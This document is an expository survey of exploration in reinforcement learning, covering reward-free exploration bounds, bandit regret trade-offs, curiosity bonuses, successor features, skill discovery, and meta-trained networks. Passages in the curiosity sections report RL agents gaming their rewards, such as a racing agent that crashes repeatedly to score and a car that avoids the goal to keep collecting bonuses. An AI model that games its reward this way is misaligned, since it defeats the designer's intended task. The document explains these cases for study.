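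A small example gives a better reason to prefer the sum of logarithms. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors at the start of each episode. The left door leads to one of 100 rooms. The right door leads to a hall 90% of the time and otherwise to one of 100 other rooms. The rooms behind each door are equally likely. To maximise entropy, the agent should take the right door in about 2% of episodes, because most of those visits end in the same hall. To maximise the sum of logarithms, it should take the right door in about 50%. It then sees each of the 100 rooms behind the right door once in about 2,000 episodes, compared with once in about 47,000 for the entropy-maximising agent. If a later reward depends on what the agent does in those rooms, the entropy-maximising agent will have too little data about them.

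### A coherent goal, under strong assumptions

These theorems show that reward-general exploration is coherent as a worst-case goal. An agent can explore in a single way that works for every reward function, with a fixed limit on how much it loses and without a prior over rewards. This is the most modest of the three readings of a general drive, applied to all reward functions. It does not produce a universal ranking of information sources, because the agent explores until it has learned about everything it can reach. It also does not fully avoid priors because, by Wald's theorem, an undominated way of exploring usually has an implied prior.

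The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can tell them apart and knows how many there are. Each on/off switch doubles the number of states, so a kitchen described by 20 switches has about a million, and the extra factor S is also about a million.

Every episode also has to begin with a reset. Cohen and colleagues' agent could fall through the ice of its frozen lake and start the next episode back on the shore. Likewise, the chef may burn down the kitchen while exploring only if someone rebuilds it exactly as it was.

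The theorems in this setting count only the episodes used for exploration. They leave out the value of ruined ingredients and of the meals the chef could have cooked in the meantime, which a Bayes-optimal agent would take into account.

Finally, the guarantees require that the agent receives the full reward function after exploring, and that the dynamics stay the same. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that receive only noisy samples of each task's reward for the actions they have recorded. If the number of tasks is unlimited, no finite number of episodes is enough for these agents, because the samples for some task will always be misleading by chance. The reward must also depend only on the state, the action and the step, so the agent cannot be rewarded for what it knows or penalised for having looked, as it can be under the desires in Gallow's model.

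### Large state spaces

When an environment has too many states to count, theorists describe each state and action by d numerical features and assume that the features determine the dynamics in some simple way. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of known features. Its algorithm prepares an agent for all such rewards in about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states.

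Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced this to d²H⁵/ε² and proved that an agent that knows its reward from the start needs at least d²H²/ε². Apart from powers of H, knowing the reward therefore does not help in the worst case. This is consistent with the hundredfold ratio for 100 states. An environment with a finite number of states is a special case of the linear model, but the model also includes harder environments, in which even an agent that knows its reward has to explore in every direction. The linear model also restricts the rewards more, because an adversary can choose only d numbers per step.

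The assumption about the dynamics is essential. Wang and colleagues also considered features that can express the value of the best policy but do not describe the dynamics simply. With these features, exploring before the reward is known can take an exponential number of episodes even in deterministic environments, where an agent that knows its reward needs only a polynomial number. The reward-free problem becomes manageable if the agent can use a simulator to jump to any state and see what an action does there, which is a much stronger form of reset.

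Other results relax the linear assumption or tighten the bounds. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2023), in *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs*, assumed that the dynamics are an unknown mixture of d known components. They showed that if the total reward per episode is at most 1, about d²/ε² episodes are necessary and sufficient, almost regardless of episode length. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends near-optimal bounds to a broad class of kernel methods, which can represent non-linear relationships.

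*On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022) gives an efficient method for several non-linear settings that does not require every part of the environment to be easy to reach. It also proves that, under one standard assumption, learning can be exponentially hard if the agent does not know the relevant features, whether or not it knows the reward. These guarantees support a general exploration drive only in environments with a suitable structure, and they do not show that a deep network can discover that structure by itself.

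### Earning while exploring

An agent may aim to earn reward while it explores or to perform well afterwards. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that these aims conflict. Their agent tries options in a bandit problem n times and then recommends one. Its cumulative regret is the total reward it lost over the n tries by not always picking the best option. Its simple regret is the difference in average reward between the best option and the one it recommends.

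A doctor who cares only about the patients in a clinical trial should minimise cumulative regret. A company testing formulas for a face cream cares mainly about the product it will eventually sell, so it should minimise simple regret.

Suppose an agent's cumulative regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than some function f(n), whatever the success rates of the options. Bubeck and colleagues proved that for any three or more options with different success rates below 1, there is an order of the options for which

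expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D · f(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that does not depend on n. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a compact version, in which simple regret is at least e^(−C · R), where R is the cumulative regret and C is a constant. The slowest possible growth for cumulative regret is logarithmic. With f(n) = log n, the lower bound on simple regret becomes (Δ/2) · n^(−D), which falls only polynomially. If the agent tries all the options equally often, its simple regret falls exponentially.

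The proof relies on the chance that the best option begins with a long run of failures. Suppose the best lunch place serves a good lunch on half of all days. An agent that wants as many good lunches as possible cannot keep returning to a place that looks bad, so it might give up after ten bad lunches in a stay of 1,000 days, or after twenty in a stay of a million. The chance of such a run at the best place is about 1 in 1,000 for ten lunches and 1 in a million for twenty, so a stay 1,000 times longer makes it only about 1,000 times less likely. An agent that divides 1,000 days equally among three places eats at each about 333 times, and the chance that every lunch at the best place is bad is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

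Trying the options in turn ignores their rewards, so it is the bandit version of reward-free exploration. Bubeck and colleagues note that its advantage is certain only when the number of tries, n, is large. When n is moderate, an agent that aims for low cumulative regret can make the better recommendation, because it spends more of its tries on the options that might be best. If an adversary can choose how small the gaps between options are for a given n, both approaches have a worst-case simple regret close to √(K/n), where K is the number of options.

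Losses during exploration can be large. If three restaurants serve a good lunch on 90%, 50% and 10% of days, a newcomer who visits them equally often for 1,000 days gets about 400 fewer good lunches than if she always went to the best one. That loss is reasonable if she is writing a guide that thousands of people will use, but not if she only wants to eat well during her stay.

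## Curiosity objectives: their hidden assumptions and their record in games

The guarantees for reward-free exploration cover environments that are small or regular enough to analyse. In larger ones, such as video games, designers usually rely on exploration bonuses. A designer can add a bonus without saying which tasks it should help with. Researchers have worked out what several popular methods assume about those tasks, and tested some of these methods in games where the agent never sees the score.

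### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses by splitting the value of a learning agent's situation into two parts. As before, s is the physical state, h is the history so far and h₀ is the agent's initial knowledge. Then

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the value of information. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is how much the agent could expect from its physical state if it had learned nothing so far.

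For the caterpillar with a 10% chance of a rich bush, the value of opportunity is 600 on the weed and 637 at the bush. If it is on the weed and already knows what the bush holds, the value is 2,845 when the bush is rich and 420 when it is empty. Subtracting 600 gives a value of information of 2,245 for a rich bush and −180 for an empty one, or about 62 on average. Under this definition, bad news has a negative value even though information is worthwhile on average. A novelty bonus, by contrast, would reward the caterpillar for inspecting the bush whatever it found there.

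| What the bonus signals | Examples | A case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| There is something to learn here | Prediction error, rarely visited states, information gain, varied actions | A source of endless novelty that has no bearing on the reward |
| This position is promising | Closeness to a goal, possession of the ball | An agent in a racing game that kept crashing because it scored points that way |
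| This position is dangerous | Penalties for surprise or for overextending a robot's joints | A driverless taxi that avoids Times Square because the adverts are unpredictable |

Some bonuses, such as empowerment, combine two signals. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. In earlier experiments with predators or flowing lava, agents given this bonus barricaded themselves in, even in a tiny corner of the room. Lidayan and colleagues explain this by splitting empowerment into a reward for varied actions and a penalty for states where actions no longer have predictable effects, such as being engulfed by lava.

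Only the bonuses in the first row look like a general drive, because the others require the designer to know roughly where reward or danger lies. But the first-row bonuses also rest on the assumption that what is new or unpredictable tends to be useful.

The best-known counterexample is the noisy television. In a hypothetical maze with nine rooms, an agent gets a prediction-error bonus of 1 when it first enters each of the eight rooms it hasn't seen. One room has a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The next channel is unpredictable, so the agent also gets a bonus of 1 for every press. With a discount factor of 0.95, pressing the button forever gives a total discounted bonus of 20, while exploring the rest of the maze gives less than 8.

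A bonus for information gain avoids this trap, because the agent learns nothing from another random picture once it has learned that the channels are random. Counting visits also works if the television has only a few channels, since they soon become familiar, but it fails if new pictures never run out. Information gain has a similar weakness in an environment full of irrelevant things to learn.

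### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can rule out such traps in theory by giving the bonus a particular form. Let φ(h) be any measure of how desirable the agent's history is, such as the number of rooms it has visited. The bonus for moving from history h to history h′ is then

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Ng and colleagues introduced this form in 1999 for measures that depend on the physical state, and Lidayan and colleagues extended it to histories. In the sum of the bonuses over a lifetime, every φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −φ(h₀) remains. That term is the same for every policy, so the bonuses don't change the ranking of policies.

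Suppose φ is 0 until the caterpillar knows what the bush holds and 100 afterwards. On the step when it first bites the bush, it receives 0.95 × 100 = 95. On every later step it receives 0.95 × 100 − 100 = −5. With discounting, these later amounts add up to −95, which cancels the initial 95.

With a 2% chance of a rich bush, the trip is worth about 400 and the weed is worth 420, so the caterpillar should stay. A plain bonus of 95 for finding out would raise the trip's value to about 490, and the caterpillar would go. With the repayments, the trip is still worth about 400.

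Lidayan and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form will lead even a perfect planner to follow a worse policy in some learning problems. If a general exploration drive does have this form, a perfect planner would behave exactly as it would without the drive, so the drive can help only agents whose learning algorithms are imperfect.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent looks for one fixed policy over many episodes, the guarantee also requires φ to be bounded and never to fall during training. Such a φ eventually stops rising by any meaningful amount, after which no policy can gain much from the bonus. Prediction error does not meet these conditions because it can go up and down indefinitely. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing part of it with the best accuracy the agent's model has so far reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy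 television cannot keep raising this accuracy.

### Information gain and exploration potential

Maximising information gain can waste an agent's time even without a television. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of three options with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1, each equally noisy. One try of any option brings the same amount of information, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps spending a fixed share of its tries on the third option. A few tries are enough to show that this option is bad, and an efficient agent would try it a number of times that grows only logarithmically with time.

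Leike's alternative takes reward into account. Exploration potential is

EP(h) = Σ p(M | h) · | V_M − V̂_M |, summing over the candidate tasks M

where V_M is what the best policy for task M would earn in that task, and V̂_M is what the agent currently expects the same policy to earn. Both are averages per step.

The newcomer's canteen is worth 0.4 a day, and she gives the noodle bar a 10% chance of being good. If the bar is good, the best policy is to eat there every day and earn 1, but she expects that policy to earn only 0.1, an error of 0.9. If the bar is bad, the best policy is to eat at the canteen, whose value she already knows, so the error is zero. Her exploration potential is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she were unsure only whether the bar serves noodles or rice, and liked both equally, her exploration potential would be zero, although a visit would still give her 0.47 bits of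 information.

Exploration potential still differs from the value of information. If she likes noodles half as much, it falls to 0.045. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal choice is then never to visit the bar, but an agent trying to bring its exploration potential to zero would go anyway. Going makes sense if the aim is asymptotic optimality, which ignores losses along the way. Leike proved that, if each environment has a clearly unique best policy, an agent can be asymptotically optimal in every environment it considers possible only if its exploration potential goes to zero. Conversely, an agent will be asymptotically optimal if its exploration potential goes to zero and it gradually switches to exploiting what it knows.

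In simulations with four options, a rule that always picked the action expected to reduce exploration potential most did better than UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, after 10,000 steps, but worse than Thompson sampling. Leike adds that the rule is generally a poor way to earn reward in more complex environments. Exploration potential depends on a prior as well as on a reward, because it is a sum weighted by the agent's beliefs.

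The opposite approach is to drop the reward altogether. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) simulates several knowledge-seeking agents, whose only reward comes from what they observe, in small mazes. Each maze contains a dispenser, a tile that gives a large reward at random intervals. An agent that maximised information gain found the dispenser early and walked past it. By step 440 it had explored over 90% of the maze and was still refining its estimates for tiles it had already visited.

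Two other agents were rewarded for observations they considered improbable. In one set of runs, the agents knew everything about the maze except the dispenser's location. Once they found it, the only thing they could not predict was when it would give a reward, so these two agents stayed there. The information-gain agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The two agents would have collected far more of the dispenser's reward, but only because it was unpredictable, and they would not have stayed if the dispenser had given a reward every time.

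Aslanides and colleagues also ran an ordinary reward-seeking Bayesian agent with two different models of the maze. When its model allowed for exactly one dispenser, the agent stopped exploring as soon as it found one. When its model allowed for others, it explored significantly more of the maze, since there might have been a better dispenser elsewhere.

### The reward prior in successor features

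Other methods prepare an agent for many rewards by storing policies in advance. Zero-shot reinforcement learning resembles reward-free exploration, except that the agent has no time to plan once it receives its reward function, so it must summarise the reward in a few numbers and look up a policy that fits them.

Successor features are a common way to do this. The method describes each state by d numbers, called features, and learns a good policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of them. Once the agent is given the real reward function, it finds the closest weighted sum, ignores any remaining difference, and follows the corresponding policy.

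Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proved that ignoring the part of the reward that the features don't fit gives the best policy on average if rewards are white noise, meaning the reward at each state is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Under this prior, the part that the features fit can't be used to predict the rest, which averages zero.

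For example, suppose three rooms stand in a row, and the agent's only feature gives the reward in the first room, which is −1. An agent that assumes rewards are white noise expects a reward of 0 in both other rooms, so it has no reason to prefer either. But if neighbouring rooms tend to have similar rewards, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.64 between the two ends, the expected rewards are −0.8 in the middle room and −0.64 in the far one, so the agent should go to the far room.

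The white-noise prior, which Ollivier calls very agnostic, depends on how the agent, or whoever collected its training data, explored. The prior measures the size of a reward function by averaging over the states in that data, which implies that rarely visited states have larger rewards. Under the prior, a state that appears a hundred times less often than another has rewards that are typically ten times as large.

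Ollivier gives several alternative priors over rewards. A smooth prior makes large differences in reward unlikely between states that follow one another. A goal-reaching prior puts all the reward at one random state, and a scattered prior puts random positive or negative rewards at several. With suitable scaling, the scattered prior approaches white noise as the number of rewards grows.

The choice of prior affects which features are worth learning, and it can favour undesirably narrow ones. Consider an agent that can go to any of 100 states and stay there, but has to summarise the reward function in a single number. It could compare the average reward in one half of the states with the average in the other half. If the rewards are white noise with a standard deviation of 1, it can expect to earn about 0.08 per step, because a half's average gives little information about any one state. If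 it instead compares just two states and goes to the better one, it can expect about 0.56. Ollivier shows that the best single feature in such a case is zero everywhere except at two states, for any prior in which rewards follow a joint normal distribution. A smooth prior of this type only moves the two states further apart, since nearby states have similar rewards.

For a goal-reaching task, the narrow feature would be nearly useless because it would detect the goal at only 2 of the 100 states. A feature that takes a different value at every state would identify the goal every time. Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of priors but says it is unclear how far this would solve the problem. The method also assumes that the agent knows the reward function exactly once the reward arrives, so it gives the agent no reason to explore after that.

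Ollivier found the same prior in VISR, a method that trains an agent to follow a set of policies that each visit different states. Apart from a difference in scaling, VISR maximises average performance under white-noise rewards, although its designers did not derive it from any distribution over tasks.

### Training tasks and skills without a reward

VISR is an unsupervised skill discovery method. These methods train an agent to carry out many different policies, or skills, that an observer could tell apart by the states the agent visits. Formally, they maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states. Two analyses examine in what sense this prepares an agent for an unknown reward.

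Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the best set of training tasks for an agent that knows nothing about its future task except that the dynamics will stay the same. In their basic case, a task is to end an episode at a goal state, which the agent can only find by trial and error. If it ends up in state g with probability ρ(g), it needs 1/ρ(g) episodes on average to find a goal there. When the goal is at g with probability p(g), the expected search time is

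Σ p(g) / ρ(g), summed over all possible goals

The average number of episodes needed is smallest when ρ(g) is proportional to the square root of p(g). Suppose that a key is in the first of two rooms with probability 0.9 and in the second with probability 0.1. The agent should try the first room in 75% of episodes and the second in 25%, which finds the key in 1.6 episodes on average. Trying the rooms in proportion to their probabilities, 90% and 10%, takes 2 episodes on average, the same as choosing each room half the time.

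If the agent doesn't know p, trying all goals equally often gives the best worst-case result. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend training on goals drawn uniformly, and show that skill discovery can produce such goals. They acknowledge that the no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a generic set of training tasks, but argue that the unchanged dynamics provide structure that the theorems don't assume.

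The result depends on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic, and the agent must get a reward only for reaching the goal or, in a more general version, for exactly matching a target sequence of states and actions. The agent must also have no memory of its failures, which makes a large difference. An agent that remembers which room it has tried finds the key in 1.1 episodes on average if it starts with the more likely room. If there are 100 rooms and the agent has no idea where the key is, it needs 100 episodes on average without memory and 50.5 with it.

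Choosing goals uniformly also depends on what counts as a separate state. If the designer divides one room into fifty states and treats another as a single state, the agent will spend fifty times as much effort on the first. Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions also applies here.

Gupta and colleagues used skill discovery to propose training tasks for a simulated point, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The trained agents then learned new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch or had first trained on a novelty bonus. They roughly matched agents trained on hand-designed tasks for the point and the half-cheetah, but not for the ant. The test tasks were to reach a position or run at a given speed, so they required behavior similar to what skill discovery had already taught the agents to vary.

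The second analysis, *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. These points fill a region with flat sides. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner of the region is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some such reward. A complete set of skills would therefore include every corner.

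Skill discovery picks only corners, but generally not all of them. With S states and A actions, there can be up to A^S corners, but skill discovery finds at most S distinct skills, barring coincidences in the geometry. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to about a million corners.

A small example shows which corners it leaves out. An agent in a flat can follow one of three policies, or any mixture of them:

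| Policy | Time in the kitchen | Time in the living room | Time in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Skill discovery keeps A and B and gives C a probability of zero, because C is too similar to the average of the other two. If the agent later gets a reward for being in the corridor, A and B each earn 0.1 per step, while C would earn 0.2.

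Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a more favourable result. The average of the skills is the best starting point when an adversary chooses the reward. The agent's loss is the reward it fails to earn plus a penalty for changing its behaviour, which grows with the change in the share of time it spends in each state. The adversary can make the rewards so large that the agent must adapt fully, so the best starting point is the one with the smallest distance to its furthest policy. Skill discovery finds this point because it looks for the policies furthest from the average.

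This guarantee also assumes that the agent can adjust its shares of time directly, without collecting data or working out which actions would produce the change. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic. The theorem concerns only the worst case, so a designer who knows something about the likely rewards may be able to choose a better starting point.

### Curiosity alone in video games

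In the largest early test of curiosity, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as their only reward. A neural network turned each screen into a short list of features, and the agent received more reward the worse it predicted the features of the next screen. The researchers recorded the game score but did not show it to the agent.

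They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will score highly without any curiosity.

The curious agents scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they computed the features. Random play is a low standard, but some scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score itself. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down.

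Burda and colleagues attribute these results largely to game designers, who lead players onward by showing them new things when they do well. In Breakout, each brick the player destroys scores points and makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent tries to stay alive. The method failed where novelty and score did not go together, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, some curious agents did worse than random play.

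Burda and colleagues then placed a reward at the far end of a maze with nine rooms. Without a bonus, the agent never found the reward. With the bonus, it usually learned to reach the reward every time, as one would expect in a maze where exploring every room leads to the goal. The researchers then added a television whose channel the agent could change. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The maze and the reward were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the television, a source of novelty unrelated to the reward.

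### Later tests

Many of the successes of exploration bonuses came from a few games with rare rewards. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared several bonuses across Atari games using the same learning algorithm. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several obstacles before scoring. But the methods that did best there often did worse in easier games than an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions. This is probably because an agent that can already find reward has less to gain from a bonus and can still be distracted by it.

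Zisselman and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, found that exploration can carry over to new game levels better than reward-seeking does. They trained agents on 200 levels of games with automatically generated levels. An agent trained only to maximise reward tends to memorise the solutions to its training levels, whereas a policy for covering as much of a level as possible is harder to memorise. Their method trains several reward-seeking agents and one exploring agent, and switches to the exploring agent when the others choose different actions. It solved 83% of new levels in a maze game and 74% in a game about collecting keys and a gem. In both games the reward is hidden in a maze, so exploring the level helps the agent reach it. The result is good evidence that a way of exploring can transfer between related levels, but weaker evidence that it would help when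 the reward has nothing to do with covering ground.

Lidayan and colleagues tested bonuses of the safe form in three small problems. The first had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When φ was the number of different levers tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. A plain bonus for varied pulls made the agent alternate between the right lever and the others indefinitely. Pulling ten different levers in a row would have earned a bonus more than twice as large as the reward.

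The second was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. With a plain bonus for distance from the bottom, the car learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would end the episode and the bonuses. When φ was the greatest distance reached so far, with some smoothing, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus. In both problems, the designers chose φ knowing that novelty and reward coincided, since the agent could find the reward only by trying new levers or by going further uphill than before.

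The third problem, by contrast, needed a bonus that discouraged exploration. An agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and it had to learn a good strategy over many such pairs. Untrained agents switched between the machines too often. Lidayan and colleagues therefore set φ to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first, and the agents learned the best strategy faster. When the researchers used the same count as a plain bonus, the agents learned to stay with the first machine that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

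## Experiments on networks trained across many tasks

An exploration bonus works only if its designer correctly guesses which kinds of novelty will be useful. Meta-reinforcement learning avoids that guess, because a network with memory learns how to explore from the reward it earns on its training tasks. In theory, perfect training would make the network Bayes-optimal for those tasks. Real networks and their training are limited, so researchers need experiments to find out how close they come and how they behave on tasks unlike their training tasks.

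### Networks that play like the Gittins index

This is easiest to check on a problem with a known solution. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-option bandit problems. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a random draw of the unknown quantities from a fixed prior. In one of the bandit problems, every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, as it was for the new drug with an index of 0.703.

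After training, the networks earned virtually the same reward as a player that always picked the option with the highest Gittins index, although nobody had given them the prior or Bayes' rule. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training but almost identically by the end.

In the bandit problems, the comparison uses rewards rather than individual choices, because several policies can be equally good. It therefore can't detect departures from Bayesian reasoning that barely reduce reward. The index rule is also exactly optimal only for an endless run with discounting, so it may be a slightly imperfect standard for episodes of 20 steps.

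Mikulik and colleagues also examined how the networks make their choices. In a two-option bandit where each try succeeds or fails, a Bayes-optimal player needs to remember only four numbers, the successes and failures for each option. The network's memory holds 512 numbers. The researchers gave both players the same history, trained another network to translate one player's memory into the other's, and checked whether a player with a translated memory still acted the same way. The translation worked approximately in both directions, which suggests that the trained network stores something equivalent to the four counts.

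This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the memories of untrained networks often translated about as well. This is probably because even a random network with memory keeps a jumbled record of its inputs, and a translator can recover the counts from that record. The translated memories also led to the right actions, which is better evidence.

### Two tests of a posterior sampler

Some researchers train networks to imitate good choices instead of maximising reward. A decision-pretrained transformer, which uses the same type of network as a language model, learns from records of play in many bandit problems. Each record is labelled with the best option, which the network learns to predict. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the probability it assigns to each option would equal the posterior probability that the option is best. Drawing actions from these probabilities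 would then be Thompson sampling.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice, using two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

The first is that only the relevant totals matter. If the quality of the noodle bar is fixed, two good lunches and two bad ones should leave the newcomer with the same beliefs, whatever order they came in. The researchers therefore sorted the records by reward, or replaced each option's rewards with different numbers that had the same total. Neither change should affect the network's choices.

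The second property is that an agent cannot expect its own beliefs to shift in a particular direction. When the newcomer looked for a queue outside an untried place, for instance, her belief could rise or fall, but on average it stayed the same. A posterior sampler's action probabilities behave the same way. If there is a queue 26% of the time, and the sampler would choose the place with probability 40% after seeing one and 5% otherwise, it should choose the place with probability 14% before looking. To test this, Chen and colleagues built two variants of the transformer that also predict rewards, so that each could generate possible continuations of a record. They then compared each variant's average action probabilities after these continuations with its current ones.

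The original transformer failed every version of the first test in three kinds of bandit problem, with p-values of about 0.0002 or far lower. Both variants also failed the first test. One failed the second test every time, and the other failed it in all but two settings. The researchers then redesigned the transformer so that the order of the record could not affect it, which guaranteed that it would pass the sorting test. It still failed when they replaced the rewards, and the redesigned variant still failed the second test.

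One variant nevertheless lost almost exactly as much reward as Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. Two agents can therefore earn similar rewards without updating their beliefs in the same way, so claims of Bayesian reasoning based on rewards alone call for caution.

The failures may be small, because with 5,000 samples per test even a slight but consistent discrepancy produces a tiny p-value. The first test also assumes that each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution of a standard form. A network whose implicit model allows restaurants to improve or decline should give recent lunches more weight. The second test does not need this assumption. The tests don't depend on which prior the network has, so a network that fails them is not a posterior sampler for any prior, including the one it was trained on.

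These results do not contradict those of Mikulik and colleagues, whose networks were trained on a different objective and given a less sensitive test. Thompson sampling isn't Bayes-optimal. On her last day in town, for example, a newcomer who used it would still have a 10% chance of visiting the noodle bar, even though she could no longer use what she learned.

### Exploration learned from reward alone

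Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, investigated when an agent explores without an exploration bonus. They fine-tuned a small language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. In their bandit problems, the agent chose among three options. Each task ended with probability 1/n after every episode, so it lasted n episodes on average. The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a player that knows the best option gets 1.

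| Mean number of episodes per task | Trained agent | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

Bayesian theory predicts less exploration in shorter tasks, as in the example of the newcomer to town. If a noodle bar has a 10% chance of being good, her threshold for a first visit falls from 0.77 to 0.53, 0.25 and 0.10 as the number of days she has in town, n, falls from 30 to 10, 3 and 1.

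The scores are only indirect evidence of this, because Rentschler and Roberts inferred exploration mainly from reward. When n is 1, the task changes after every episode, so nothing the agent learned in earlier episodes helps. Even a perfect agent would be unlikely to beat random play, so the score would fall to about zero whether or not the agent was exploring.

The researchers also varied the agent's memory, measured in tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input). In the bandit problems, the agent scored highest with 256 tokens, at 0.792, compared with 0.704 with 1,024. Its score fell to 0.574 with 128 tokens, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. In Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, episodes are longer and the agent needed more memory. Its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

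In the bandit problems, the score hardly changed when training ignored all reward after the current episode. Rentschler and Roberts had expected exploration to disappear, since the agent would then gain nothing from information it could use only later. They suggest that the transformer's value estimates vary with its history, seemingly at random, so that picking the highest estimate resembles Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that this mechanism has no theoretical proof.

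A simpler possible explanation is that the agent is greedy, meaning that it cares only about its next reward. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An untried option then has an expected rate of 1/2, and an option that has failed once has an expected rate of 1/3, so a greedy agent will switch to an untried option after a single failure. In a bandit problem with three options, this rule alone will often lead the agent to try several of them.

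The researchers also cite as evidence of exploration that the agent's choices varied between trials at first and became more consistent later. But they began each trial with a different record of random play in the agent's memory. These records may have caused the early variation, and a greedy agent could show it too.

In Frozen Lake, ignoring later episodes did lower the score, from 0.670 to 0.408. This is better evidence that the agent had learned to gather information for later use, since a greedy agent has less to guide it when it must take many steps before any reward. Over ten trials in one grid, the agent spent 85% of its steps during the first three episodes in the starting cell and the cell next to it, compared with 73% from the eighth episode onward. The researchers nevertheless describe its early behaviour as wide exploration. The share of steps that ended in a hole changed more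 clearly, falling from 9% to almost zero. In some trials the agent never found the goal, and in others it found it early by chance and then stopped exploring.

Reward and memory can evidently be enough to produce some exploration, so designers do not always need to add an exploration bonus. But exploration that appears because it increases reward in the training tasks is not a drive independent of reward.

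### The cost of a wrong prior

A network that has learned the best way to explore its training tasks will use it on other tasks too, including ones where it is a mistake. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on how much this can cost an agent that uses Thompson sampling in a bandit problem. Compared with using the correct prior, its expected loss is at most

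2H² · D · B

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of any two options. D is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If 11% of noodle bars are good and the newcomer believes that 10% are, the distance is 0.01.

With a distance of 0.01 and a reward range of 1, an agent that acts for 10 steps loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. From 50 steps on, the bound is uninformative because it is at least as large as the most the agent could lose. At 100 steps, for example, the formula gives 200, but the agent could lose at most 100.

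The bound grows with H² because both the probability of a changed action and the reward that such a change can lose grow with H. Averaged over what the agent might have seen so far, the beliefs that follow from the two priors differ by at most 2D at each step. Thompson sampling acts on one random draw from its beliefs, so the wrong prior changes its action with a probability of at most 2D per step, or 2DH over the whole run. In the worst case, a single changed action could affect the rest of the run and lose up to H times B in reward. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed pairs of priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so no general bound for Thompson sampling can grow more slowly than H².

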